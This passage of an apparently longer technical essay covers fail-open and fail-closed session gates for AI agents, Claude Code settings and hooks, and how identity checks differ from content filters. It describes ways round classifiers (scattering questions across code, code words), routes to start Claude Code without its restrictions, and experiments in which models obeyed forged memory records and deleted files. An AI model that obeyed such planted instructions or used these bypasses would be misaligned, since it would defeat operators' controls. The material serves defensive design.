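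The researchers also built 936 artificial cases from 13 recorded actions. In most of these cases, the permissions or evidence changed just before the action. A method that kept using the old approval acted unsafely in 702 cases. A method that discarded all earlier approval never acted unsafely, but it reached the right outcome in only 25% of cases when it could get only four answers to its requests. The framework reached the right outcome in 91.7% of cases with four answers and in all cases with eight, and it never acted unsafely. The researchers designed these cases around the dependencies that the framework tracks, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would help in practice.

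Two copies of another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged whether the changes in the customer-service tasks were safe, and a person settled their disagreements. If both copies made the same mistake, nobody would have caught it. The framework also depends on developers to list the facts and consequences that matter for each tool. It never treats an unknown condition on that list as satisfied, but if a developer leaves network isolation off the list, the framework cannot detect that the fact is missing.

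## The case for refusing when the check cannot decide, and what it costs

A gate can sometimes get missing information by trying again, for instance by repeating a network test. But if the staff directory is down, a repeated query fails too, and the gate must either start the billing release without an answer or refuse to start it.

The usual advice is to refuse. It goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that lists eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Nobody has access by default, and the designer lists the conditions for granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with having the idea in 1965, on a page reproduced in *Principles*, Levchenko's (2017) slides for a computer security course.

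Saltzer and Schroeder give two practical reasons for refusing by default. First, the designers of a large system will overlook something, and it is safer if nobody can reach what they overlooked. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause refusals, which people detect quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in people it should keep out, and nobody may notice.

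Strictly, this principle covers oversights and design mistakes, not a crash in the directory that a well-designed gate relies on. CS 161, a security course at Berkeley, extends it to crashes with the example of a firewall. A firewall forwards a packet of data only after deciding to, so when it fails, it forwards nothing. If it forwarded everything, an attacker could get through by waiting for a crash or causing one.

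### "Fail-safe" has two opposite meanings

*Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* uses "fail safe" to describe a security-critical program that denies service as soon as it detects a problem. OpenAI uses the same term for the opposite behaviour in Guardrails, a library of automatic checks on a model's inputs and outputs. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library's "fail-safe" mode continues when a check fails to run, and its "fail-secure" mode raises an exception. Mend, a security company, uses both terms as OpenAI does in its own library.

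These names probably come from electric door locks. When the power fails, a fail-safe lock opens so that people can get out, and a fail-secure lock stays shut. In a product's documentation, "fail-safe" may refer to either behaviour, so readers need to check which one it means. The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" avoid this confusion.

### The argument for failing closed

The argument that a session gate should fail closed has four premises:

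- Before the start, the agent has done nothing that anybody would have to undo.
- A run that starts wrongly may do harm that nobody can reverse.
- Missing context is often a sign of misconfiguration or interference.
- People notice a refused start, but they may not notice a run that the gate wrongly allowed.

All four are roughly true of an ordinary billing release, but the exceptions account for most of the downside of failing closed.

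### Is there really nothing to undo?

Stopping a run causes the least disruption at the start. If the gate refuses to start the release of version 4.2, customers keep using the previous version and the employee can try again in an hour. Stopping the release halfway through could leave the database partly changed.

This doesn't hold for a paused run. If the deployment agent paused between two database changes, refusing to resume it leaves the billing service with the first change but not the second. A company can reduce this risk by letting the agent pause only at points where the system could safely stay for a few days. Cancelling needs an exemption, as in CNOE's draft, because refusing a cancellation leaves the agent running.

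A more basic objection is that doing nothing can also be harmful. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* argues that the 1975 principle rests on an unstated assumption that a system's purpose is to use information. Someone who is refused more information is no worse off than before. That may not be true of systems that control physical objects.

One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. Attackers flooded its internet connection with traffic, and the heaters kept rebooting to try to reconnect until the heating shut down. According to Massacci, the residents had a freezing week before somebody disconnected the system by hand and reconnected it behind a firewall. He also cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots could not override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty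 sensor readings.

The billing release is like these cases if the live version is charging customers twice and version 4.2 is the fix, because every hour of delay means more double charges. Availability has also long been part of security. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorised denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation.

A gate also makes runs less available because it depends on other services. Suppose it needs facts from five services that fail independently and are each up 99.9% of the time. All five are up at once about 99.5% of the time, so a company that starts 200 runs a day would have about one undecided request a day, even if every caller was legitimate. Retrying for a minute would clear the shorter faults. The gate should also request only facts that could change its decision, because each additional service can also fail.

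### Work that cannot wait

Faults often share a cause. One network failure can take down both the billing service and the staff directory, so the gate may be least able to decide during an emergency. The employee may still be able to release the fix by hand, since the gate stops only the agent, but that helps less if the team relies on the agent and hasn't done a manual release for a year.

A better solution is an emergency route that the company sets up in advance. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which has an alarm. Outsiders can't come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency.

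For the deployment agent, the gate could keep a short list of on-call engineers for when the directory is down. An engineer on the list would prove their identity with a hardware key, and a second engineer would confirm the request. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend requiring two keys where feasible, so that no single accident or deception is enough to defeat the protection. The run would then get a credential that works only on the billing service and expires after an hour, and the security team would get an alert.

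With this route, the gate still requires evidence before it starts the run, so it doesn't fail open. The evidence comes from a source the outage has not affected. Typing "this is urgent" into the prompt would not count as evidence.

### How bad can a wrong start be?

Some harm from a wrongly started run is permanent. Nobody can recall a customer list once the agent has emailed it to a stranger. At Cline, the attacker used an exposed credential eight days after the company had removed the faulty workflow.

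But many agents can't do much harm. If an agent can only read public documentation and write summaries, refusing to start it during a directory outage wastes working time and protects almost nothing. *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* makes an exception for cases where denying service is much worse than continuing. A company should therefore choose, for each agent, whether it starts when the check can't decide.

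The gate can also start the run with fewer permissions. If it has identified the caller but the network check was inconclusive, it could issue credentials for the test systems only, as it might during a release freeze. This doesn't work when the gate can't identify the caller, because it has no basis for granting any permissions.

### Is missing context a warning sign?

A missing field is sometimes a clear sign of a wider problem with the request. If the program that builds the request has left out the isolation field, somebody has misconfigured the program, and the request's other fields may be wrong too. An employee could also have removed a field to get past a badly written rule.

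More often, the cause is probably something ordinary, such as a slow server. The pattern of missing answers helps distinguish these cases. If the directory is down for the whole company, a missing answer is no evidence against any one caller. If one employee's requests keep arriving without the isolation field and everyone else's include it, someone should find out why. A company can estimate how often missing context means trouble by investigating a sample of its undecided requests.

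### Do people notice?

A fault in LiteLLM, software that relays requests to models from different companies, shows how a check can wrongly pass. According to the release notes for version 1.91.3, text checks on one of its interfaces had been scanning an empty payload instead of the user's text and tool output. An empty payload contains nothing objectionable, so the checks presumably passed and the service seemed to work normally. If the fault had made every check refuse, users would have complained almost immediately.

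Nobody notices a refusal unless they are waiting for the result. If the gate refuses a run scheduled for two in the morning, the work may go undone for days, so refused scheduled runs need an alert.

When people do notice, they may switch the gate off rather than repair it, as an employee might after it has blocked their work three times in a week. Massacci quotes another of the 1975 principles, *psychological acceptability*, which is that protection should be easy enough for people to apply routinely and automatically. A gate that has been switched off gives less protection than one that fails open on one request in 200, which still checks the other 199.

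Administrators can lock the gate's settings so that employees can't remove it, but employees may then move to a tool without a gate. Making mistaken refusals rare and quick to resolve is more effective. Each refusal should name the missing fact and the person who can supply it. The company should also count mistaken refusals, because a rising number is an early sign that people will start looking for ways around the gate.

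### When refusing costs less than starting

Massacci notes that a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue tells organisations to select an appropriate failure mode, such as open or closed, but doesn't tell them how. Comparing expected costs gives a rule. For a request with missing context, let:

- *p* be the chance that the run is unauthorised, given that the context is missing
- *L* be the average loss if an unauthorised run starts
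- *D* be the cost of delaying a legitimate run

Starting the run has an expected loss of *pL*, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*. The gate should therefore refuse when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*).

Suppose that delaying an authorised billing release costs $200 and an unauthorised release costs $50,000 on average. These figures and all those below are illustrative. The gate should then refuse an undecided request if the chance that it is unauthorised is above 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4%. Even if 99 out of 100 undecided requests are legitimate, the gate should refuse them all, because the remaining 1% is above that threshold.

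| Run | *D* | *L* | Refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary billing release | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Urgent fix for double charging | $20,000 | $50,000 | 29% |
| Summary of public documents | $20 | $100 | 17% |

The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the share of requests with missing context that are unauthorised. It may be higher than the unauthorised share of all requests, because unauthorised requests may lack context more often. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unauthorised, and context is missing from half of the unauthorised requests but only 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 50 unauthorised and 999 legitimate ones have missing context, so *p* is 50 / 1,049, or about 4.8%. At that value, the gate should refuse the ordinary release and start the other two runs.

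During a complete directory outage, context is missing from every request, so *p* falls back to one in 1,000. This is below the 0.4% threshold, so the rule now favours starting even the ordinary release.

That result holds only if people don't change their behaviour. If they learn that the gate opens whenever the directory is down, some will save their unauthorised requests for an outage, and an attacker may cause one. Unauthorised requests would only need to become about four times as common during outages to push *p* above the threshold. For an agent with access to production, this is a good reason to fail closed even when the missing context is no evidence against the caller.

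*L* must also include rare disasters. An average loss of $50,000 could mean that one unauthorised run in 100 costs $5 million and the rest cost nothing, and a company that has seen only a few harmless cases would badly underestimate *L*. *D* tends to grow with the length of the delay. Before applying the rule, the gate should try to get the missing fact, since repeating a query costs far less than either mistake.

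### Claude Code's policy fetch

A company can have Anthropic's servers deliver the managed settings that contain its gate, but an employee's computer has no gate until those settings arrive.

Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* explains that Claude Code fetches these settings when it starts and again every hour. If the startup fetch fails, Claude Code by default uses the settings from the last successful fetch. If the computer has never fetched any, Claude Code continues without them and applies only the settings that the company has installed on the device. It warns the user in interactive sessions.

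The old settings are much better than none, because the gate still runs and the employee is missing only the recent changes. However, one of those changes could be this morning's release freeze.

Even a successful fetch can leave a short gap at first launch, when the session runs without the restrictions. When a developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings. If they take longer, the session opens while the fetch continues. It also opens without waiting if there are no saved settings and the developer doesn't need to sign in. A person could do little before the settings arrive, but a script that supplies its prompt at launch might start work without the restrictions. A user can also recreate the gap by deleting the file of saved settings.

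Setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to true makes Claude Code fail closed, meaning it waits at startup for fresh settings and exits if it can't get them. Claude Code saves the flag with the other settings, so it also applies to later launches. But if the flag is delivered with the remote settings, it can't protect the first launch, because Claude Code doesn't have it until those settings arrive. Anthropic therefore lets administrators install the flag on the device as well, which presumably also deals with users who delete the saved file.

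Login commands such as `claude auth login` still work when the flag is on. Expired credentials can make the fetch fail, so without this exemption an employee could have no way to sign in again. The exemption adds little risk, because logging in doesn't start an agent.

The main drawback of refusing is lockout. If the company's network can't reach `api.anthropic.com`, nobody covered by the flag can start Claude Code, so Anthropic advises administrators to check the connection before turning the flag on. Refusing adds less disruption during a complete outage at that address, because these employees presumably couldn't reach the model either.

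A mistake in the settings could be worse. If an administrator saves settings in which no field is valid, Claude Code normally keeps the last version it accepted, but it exits if the flag is on. The settings apply to everybody in the organisation, so the administrator can't release them to a small group first. Anthropic recommends validating changes on a test machine.

The flag also has gaps. A session that uses another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, doesn't fetch these settings, so it starts without waiting. On an unmanaged computer, a user can switch providers by setting an environment variable. The hourly refresh fails open whether or not the flag is on. Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and recommends device-installed settings for stronger enforcement.

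Continuing by default makes sense for companies that use managed settings mainly for preferences, such as which model to use, but it makes less sense when the settings contain the session gate. Anthropic seems to have accepted this reasoning for companies that deliver the settings from their own server, called a Claude apps gateway. Claude Code exits if it can't reach that gateway at startup, even without the flag.

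### Claude Code's hooks

The hook can still fail after the settings arrive. On most events, Claude Code goes ahead when a hook crashes, times out or can't start. If the administrator mistypes the path to the gate's script, the script never runs and employees' prompts reach the model unchecked.

An overloaded policy engine has the same effect. If it doesn't respond to the prompt hook within the default 30 seconds, Claude Code cancels the hook, discards its output and sends the prompt to the model. The gate is therefore most likely to let prompts through unchecked when the policy engine is busiest.

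Since version 2.1.295, administrators can prevent this by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`, which works on hooks that run a command or send an HTTP request. Anthropic counts each of these as a failure:

- The command can't start, for example because the script doesn't exist.
- The command exits with a code other than 0 or 2, even if its output allows the action.
- The HTTP connection fails, or the server returns an error.
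- The hook reaches its time limit.
- The hook returns output that Claude Code can't parse or that doesn't fit the required format.

A failure then has the same effect as exit code 2, so if the prompt hook fails, the prompt never reaches the model. The setting also corrects the common mistake of exiting with code 1 to refuse a request. It can't turn the session-start hook into a gate, though, because exit code 2 doesn't block anything there.

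The setting isn't available for hooks that call a tool through MCP, so Claude Code continues if the MCP server isn't connected or the tool returns an error. A company that reaches its policy engine through MCP should therefore use a command or HTTP hook for the gate. The setting also has no effect on hooks that run in the background.

Hooks that run when the agent tries to stop also fail open. Exit code 2 from one of these hooks sends the agent back to work. If they failed closed, a hook that couldn't run would keep the agent working, and Anthropic points out that the agent can't repair such a hook.

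On Windows, if Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a command shell that comes with Git for Windows, some failing hooks on tool calls block the call even when `onFailure` isn't set. Installing Git for Windows can make the same hooks fail open, which lets the call proceed. Setting `onFailure` explicitly prevents this change.

Anthropic's Agent SDK has a different default. Developers can check prompts with a callback, a function in their own program, and the SDK blocks the prompt if the callback times out. Anthropic says this is because the callback may be a policy gate that "must not fail open". The same reasoning would apply to a command hook that acts as a gate. But many command hooks do small chores, such as adding text to the prompt, and blocking the employee whenever one of those crashed would be a nuisance.

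A company can test how its gate handles a failed check by temporarily renaming the gate's script and submitting a prompt. If the prompt gets through, the gate fails open. If Claude Code blocks the prompt, somebody has to restore the script by hand, because the agent can't receive a request to fix it.

### Defaults in guardrail libraries

OpenAI's Guardrails library continues by default when a check hits an error. Its Python documentation gives the default as `raise_guardrail_errors=False`, and its TypeScript documentation gives the same default. OpenAI labelled version 0.2.1 of the Python package a preview, so developers should check the default in the version they install.

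With this default, a check that fails to run returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as a check that finds nothing wrong. OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name. Unlike an outage, a misspelled model name won't clear up by itself, so the check will fail on every request until somebody corrects it, and each failure will look like a pass.

A developer who uses the library for a session gate should set `raise_guardrail_errors` to true. The gate should also run in the library's "preflight" stage, which runs before the model call, rather than the "input" stage, which runs at the same time as the call. The application then has to treat the exception as a refusal. If it catches every error and retries without the checks, the gate still fails open.

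Mend's library also continues by default when a check doesn't run, but it sets the `execution_failed` field in the result to true. An application can read this field and refuse to continue, which it couldn't do if a check that didn't run looked the same as one that passed.

NVIDIA has moved towards failing closed in NeMo Guardrails, another library of this kind. According to its release notes, the IORails component now distinguishes a policy block from a check that failed to run, and it fails closed if a check on streamed output fails. It also reports an error when it can't parse the result of a content-safety check, whereas it previously counted such results as passes.

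## How authorising a session differs from filtering each turn

An employee on the release team and one in customer support can type the same sentence, "release version 4.2 of the billing service". A content filter that checks only the sentence has to treat both requests alike. A session gate can start the run for the first employee and refuse it for the second, because it checks who has logged in and what that person is authorised to do.

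AI.Sentinel's *Authorization overview* describes a small security library with both kinds of check. Its detection checks classify text, for example as a prompt injection (text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions). Its authorisation checks use the caller's identity and roles. Under the documentation's example rules, only administrators may run shell commands, so an agent can't run even a harmless one for a junior developer. AI.Sentinel applies its rules to tool calls, but the same distinction holds for a check on the whole run.

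| | Session gate | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May this caller start this agent, for this task, in this environment? | Is this text harmful or prohibited? |
| Evidence | Logins, stored permissions, tests of the environment | The words of the prompt, the reply or a tool's output |
| Timing | Before the run | At every turn, often while the model is writing |
| Typical error | A wrong record, which gives the same wrong answer every time | A misjudged text, which may pass if somebody rewords it |
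| Who can influence the input | Administrators, and anyone who steals a login | The caller, and anyone whose text the agent reads |

The two kinds of error need different repairs. If an administrator adds the wrong person to the release team, the gate admits that person every time until somebody corrects the record. A missing rule can last just as long. By default, AI.Sentinel allows any tool call that no rule covers, so one forgotten rule lets everybody use a tool.

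A filter's mistakes depend on wording, so an honest employee can often get past a false alarm by rephrasing the request, but an attacker can get past a correct refusal the same way. The filter's designer also has to choose a threshold, and a lower one catches more harmful text but interrupts more harmless work. Looking up a permission doesn't involve this trade-off.

### A filter that runs first is still a filter

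A check that runs before the agent starts can still be a content filter rather than a session gate. In blocking mode, OpenAI's example guardrail against maths homework finishes before the agent starts, but it still checks the wording of a question. A classifier that estimates from the prompt whether the writer is authorised is also a content filter, because its estimate depends on wording, and anyone can learn to write like a release manager.

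Authorisation can also be checked after a session has started. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to compare each sensitive tool call with the written scope of the job before the tool runs. The comparison covers the target, the action, the calling identity and the dates the client has agreed to for the work. A filter can't determine those dates from the text of a command.

A developer can classify a check by changing one input at a time. The check uses identity if the result can change when a different caller sends the same text, and it judges content if the result can change when the same caller rewords the task. Some checks do both.

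### Four combinations of caller and request

Suppose the company prohibits using its deployment agent to attack anybody's systems. The table shows what happens to a harmless-sounding request and a prohibited one if both controls work as intended.

| Request | Caller with rights to the agent | Caller without rights |
|---|---|---|
| "Release version 4.2 of the billing service" | Gate and filter both allow it | Gate refuses it; filter would allow it |
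| "Break into a competitor's billing service and copy its price list" | Gate allows it; filter blocks it | Gate refuses it; filter would block it too |

Only the gate stops the customer support employee from releasing the billing service. A better filter wouldn't help, because the text contains nothing for it to flag. The company could give the filter the caller's name and permissions, but ordinary code can look up permissions more reliably than a classifier.

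Only the filter stops the authorised employee from attacking the competitor. CNOE's gate, for example, would let the run start regardless of what the employee had typed. A stricter gate could give the run credentials only for the billing service. That would limit the damage inside the company, but an agent with internet access doesn't need the company's credentials to attack someone else's server.

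When an unauthorised caller makes the prohibited request, either the gate or the filter can block it, so one can fail without harm. The gate would normally refuse first, so the filter would not need to run. The company may still want to run it on the refused text, because an employee who asks for an attack needs a different response from one who picked the wrong agent by mistake.

In the remaining case, legitimate work can proceed only if both controls allow the request. Most requests are presumably of this kind, so even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people.

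### How false alarms add up

Let *f* be the share of harmless turns that a filter wrongly flags. If the turns are independent, the chance that a harmless session of *n* turns has at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the filter interrupts about 39% of harmless 100-turn sessions at least once (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>).

A gate that decides once per run doesn't have more chances to make a mistake as the session gets longer. Even if it runs on every prompt, as a Claude Code hook does, it gives the same answer each time because it checks the same records. Outages are an exception. If a gate fails closed and can't reach its policy engine on 0.5% of prompts, it would interrupt the same 39% of sessions, assuming the outages are independent.

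A false alarm that stops the billing release on its sixtieth turn could also leave the database partly changed, which a mistaken refusal at the start can't do.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters of this kind, trained to recognise harmful text from a written set of rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), refused 0.38% of production traffic. The newer version flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month from 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment, meaning the classifier ran on real traffic without affecting it.

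If each query is one turn and every flag is a false alarm, these rates have the following effect:

| Share of turns flagged | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.38% | 4% | 32% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

The rates in the first two rows somewhat overstate the problem because they include correct refusals. The improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% is also less clear than it looks, because the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final system. The final system's main advantages were that it needed far less computing power and testers found fewer ways past it.

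### Real turns are not independent

False alarms are more common in some subjects than in others. Sharma and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At those rates, ten independent questions would have about a 14% chance of triggering at least one false alarm if they came from MMLU, and about a 95% chance if they came from GPQA. They also found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms.

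When false flags cluster in certain sessions, the filter interrupts fewer sessions overall but interrupts those ones more often. Suppose one session in 50 is about a difficult subject, and the filter flags a quarter of the harmless turns in those sessions and none elsewhere. The average is still 0.5% of turns. But with 100 turns per session, the filter interrupts about 2% of sessions, including almost every one on the difficult subject, instead of the 39% expected if flags fell at random. A company that looks only at the average could miss that the filter has become unusable for one team.

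A company should therefore estimate the effect on its own agents by counting interrupted sessions directly, by type of work. Calculating it from a published per-turn rate gives a rough estimate at best, especially for a deployment agent, whose prompts are very different from chemistry questions.

### Harmful text that gets through

Filters can miss harmful exchanges as well as raise false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways around the older constitutional classifiers, which judged the input and the output separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across functions in a piece of code, then ask the model to reassemble and answer it. The attacker could also have the model use code words, such as calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless by itself.

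Both attacks exploit a filter that checks too little text at once. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt together with the reply as the model writes it. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in about 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is roughly half the rate, but two cases are too few for a precise ratio.

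Running this classifier on everything took a lot of compute, so the final system first checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, which takes little compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. No single technique got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

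These are strong results for a filter, but an attacker who needs only one success can keep trying, as the testers did. A company that knows who the caller is can suspend the account after repeated flags, whereas a filter that doesn't identify the caller evaluates each attempt separately.

### When the model decides which instructions to obey

Without an outside check, the model has to decide which of its instructions have authority. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tests how well models do this. Leong heavily corrected the paper in a revision dated 20 October and told readers not to cite the first version, from August 2026, for its headline results. The figures below come from the revision.

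In the basic design, an agent manages files and has a tool that can delete them all. It consults a memory of stored notes, which includes a genuine record with an instruction to preserve the files. Leong adds a forged record with a claim of administrative authority and an instruction to delete files.

One experiment put a check between the model and the tool. The software around the agent would carry out a deletion only with a valid token, a signed permission that the model could not issue to itself. Leong gave four models the forged record but no authorisation, with 316 to 450 trials in each condition:

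| Model | Trials in which it attempted the deletion | Deletions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Leong stresses that the zeros in the last column follow from the design. The software rejects every deletion without a token, so any model would have scored zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted a deletion, so its trials don't test the check. With authorisation, the other three models' deletions went through in 97.5% to 98.2% of trials, so the check wasn't simply blocking everything.

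The attempt rates depend heavily on the set-up. In a broader experiment, Leong tried 50 differently worded forgeries on 29 models, with a system prompt that did not prohibit deletion. The average model attempted a deletion in 20.2% of trials. The rate falls to 12.9% when counting only attempts that would have removed the protected directory, and to 1.21% when counting only those that named it. Leong chose the 1.21% rule before collecting the data and the 12.9% rule afterwards. In a separate test on 15 models, with new forgeries and a system prompt that banned deletion, the rate was 1.76%.

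Wording also mattered. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a forgery full of phrases such as "SYSTEM-ROOT" and "OVERRIDE", but it deleted the files in 84% of trials when a calm note said that routine maintenance required the deletion. In another control, all ten models tested obeyed a casual request from a colleague who claimed no authority and said the directory held old scratch files. The models seem to have acted on what they found in memory whether or not it sounded official.

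The August version had claimed that GPT-4.1-mini recognised the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files anyway in 99.3%, but the keyword count behind that claim mostly picked up denials, such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". When Leong repeated the experiment, the model deleted the files in all 150 trials, and two other models acting as judges never agreed that it had called the claim fabricated. It apparently believed the record. A company therefore can't count on the model to notice a forgery, let alone act on its suspicion.

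Leong is an independent researcher who released no code or data with the revision, and no one else has replicated the results. The commercial models ran behind an institutional gateway, so their exact versions are uncertain. These doubts matter more for the attempt rates than for the zeros, which follow from the design.

### What the outside check could and could not stop

Leong then tested the outside checks on real files in a sandbox, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each genuine memory record carried a code computed from its contents and a secret key. The software verified this code before the model received the record. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned, so those trials ended before any model ran.

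In other trials, before each run, the software issued a token that allowed deletions in one folder. The model never saw the token, and the software checked it whenever the model tried to delete something. The models tried 83 times to delete files outside the folder, and none of the attempts succeeded. In 34 of them, the path appeared to be inside the folder but led elsewhere through a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut. Checking only the path's text would have allowed all 34, but the software blocked them because it followed the link to its real target.

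Leong calls this a test of whether the checks work correctly, which is a weaker claim than saying they would withstand a determined attacker. Even deterministic checks can contain bugs. In separate testing, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the age check. Leong fixed the bug, which an attacker would have needed the secret key to exploit.

In 42 trials, a record with a valid code contained an attacker's request to delete files inside the permitted folder. The agent deleted the files in 31 of those trials. The code proved which system had signed the record, and the token proved that the run could delete files in that folder, but neither could show that anybody wanted those files deleted.

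### The case for filters

A gate would let this confused deputy through, because the caller, the agent and the permissions are all valid. The billing release has the same weakness if a test report contains an instruction to roll customers back to an old version. The employee is allowed to release the service and the agent is allowed to do it for them, so the run has the permission it needs to cause the outage. Similarly, in Cline's case, a maintainer authorised to start the agent could have given it a stranger's text to read.

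A filter on the test report might detect an instruction in what should be only results, and stop the agent before it acts. It would catch a blatant command more reliably than a polite note about routine maintenance, since many genuine records contain similar notes. The filter is therefore a useful second layer, but it can't replace limits on what the run may do.

Filters also cover harmful requests made with a valid login, whether by an employee who has turned against the company or by a thief using the employee's account. Both look like valid callers at the gate, so the first sign of trouble may be the text of the request.

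One of the five example threats in AI.Sentinel's documentation, hostile text that leads the model to call a privileged tool, calls for both detection and authorisation. Detection may catch the text, and if it doesn't, authorisation may still block the call. The two checks use different evidence, so wording that gets past the filter doesn't help the caller pass the authorisation check.

### GPT-6 Astra: the caller's identity changes what the model refuses

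Some requests are harmful from one person and useful from another. A company's security team may ask for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. A criminal could send the same request. A filter that treats both requests alike will either hinder the security team by refusing or help the criminal by allowing them.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted.

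The release of GPT-6 Astra in September increased the potential harm from misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get the model first and that paying customers would get it in the following days.

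The public version handles defensive work such as secure code review and patching but refuses to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Approved customers can get fewer refusals. As of November 2026, OpenAI had two approval levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
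| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

In its plan of 1 September, OpenAI expected to extend advanced access from a small group of testers to Daybreak Blue. In November, users still needed Daybreak Red for Astra to refuse fewer requests, though OpenAI was working on the extension.

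Evidence of identity comes from outside the conversation, so writing "I am a penetration tester" in the prompt doesn't change the caller's approval. Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue must verify their identity and register a physical security key. They can't apply for Daybreak Red, which is for approved organisations.

Even after approval, refusals are reduced only if an administrator has enabled Daybreak for the right users or projects and it is also on for the request. With older models, a request through OpenAI's API that didn't specify a level got the highest one available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets the standard refusals. This default is safer because a program that leaves out the field no longer gets extra capabilities by accident.

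Identity can also make the model stricter. Astra refuses more kinds of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The content of a request still matters at every level, and some safeguards remain even with Daybreak Red. The system is therefore a hybrid, in which facts about the caller determine how cautiously the model and its filters treat the text.

The text-based layers are imperfect by themselves. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's refusals, but in the released product they would also have to get past separate classifiers. OpenAI chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests succeed.

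OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring covers all external use in which the model has tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. It gives no false-alarm rate, but a monitor has more chances to make a mistake during a longer task.

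Daybreak approval establishes who the customer is, but not whether they own a particular server. OpenAI's terms limit the work to systems that customers own or have permission to test, and developers must enforce that limit in their own software, for example by checking each tool call against the agreed scope. OpenAI also bars customers from using Daybreak in products that serve outside users. Otherwise, a vetted company's chatbot could become a confused deputy, giving anyone who used it the access OpenAI approved for the company.

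## How long a permission given at the start stays good

Suppose the gate approves the billing release at nine o'clock. The tests are slow, so the run is still going at ten, when a manager moves the employee off the release team. The approval was correct at nine, but the employee would no longer pass the same check.

At ten, the agent might also open a test report in which an outsider has planted an instruction to roll customers back to an old version. Running the gate again would catch the team change, because the policy engine would no longer find the employee on the release team, but it would miss the planted instruction, because the caller, the agent, the task and the environment are the same as they were at nine. To catch it, a check would have to take into account what the agent has read since the start.

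### Time of check and time of use

Programmers call the general problem *time of check to time of use*. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old result.

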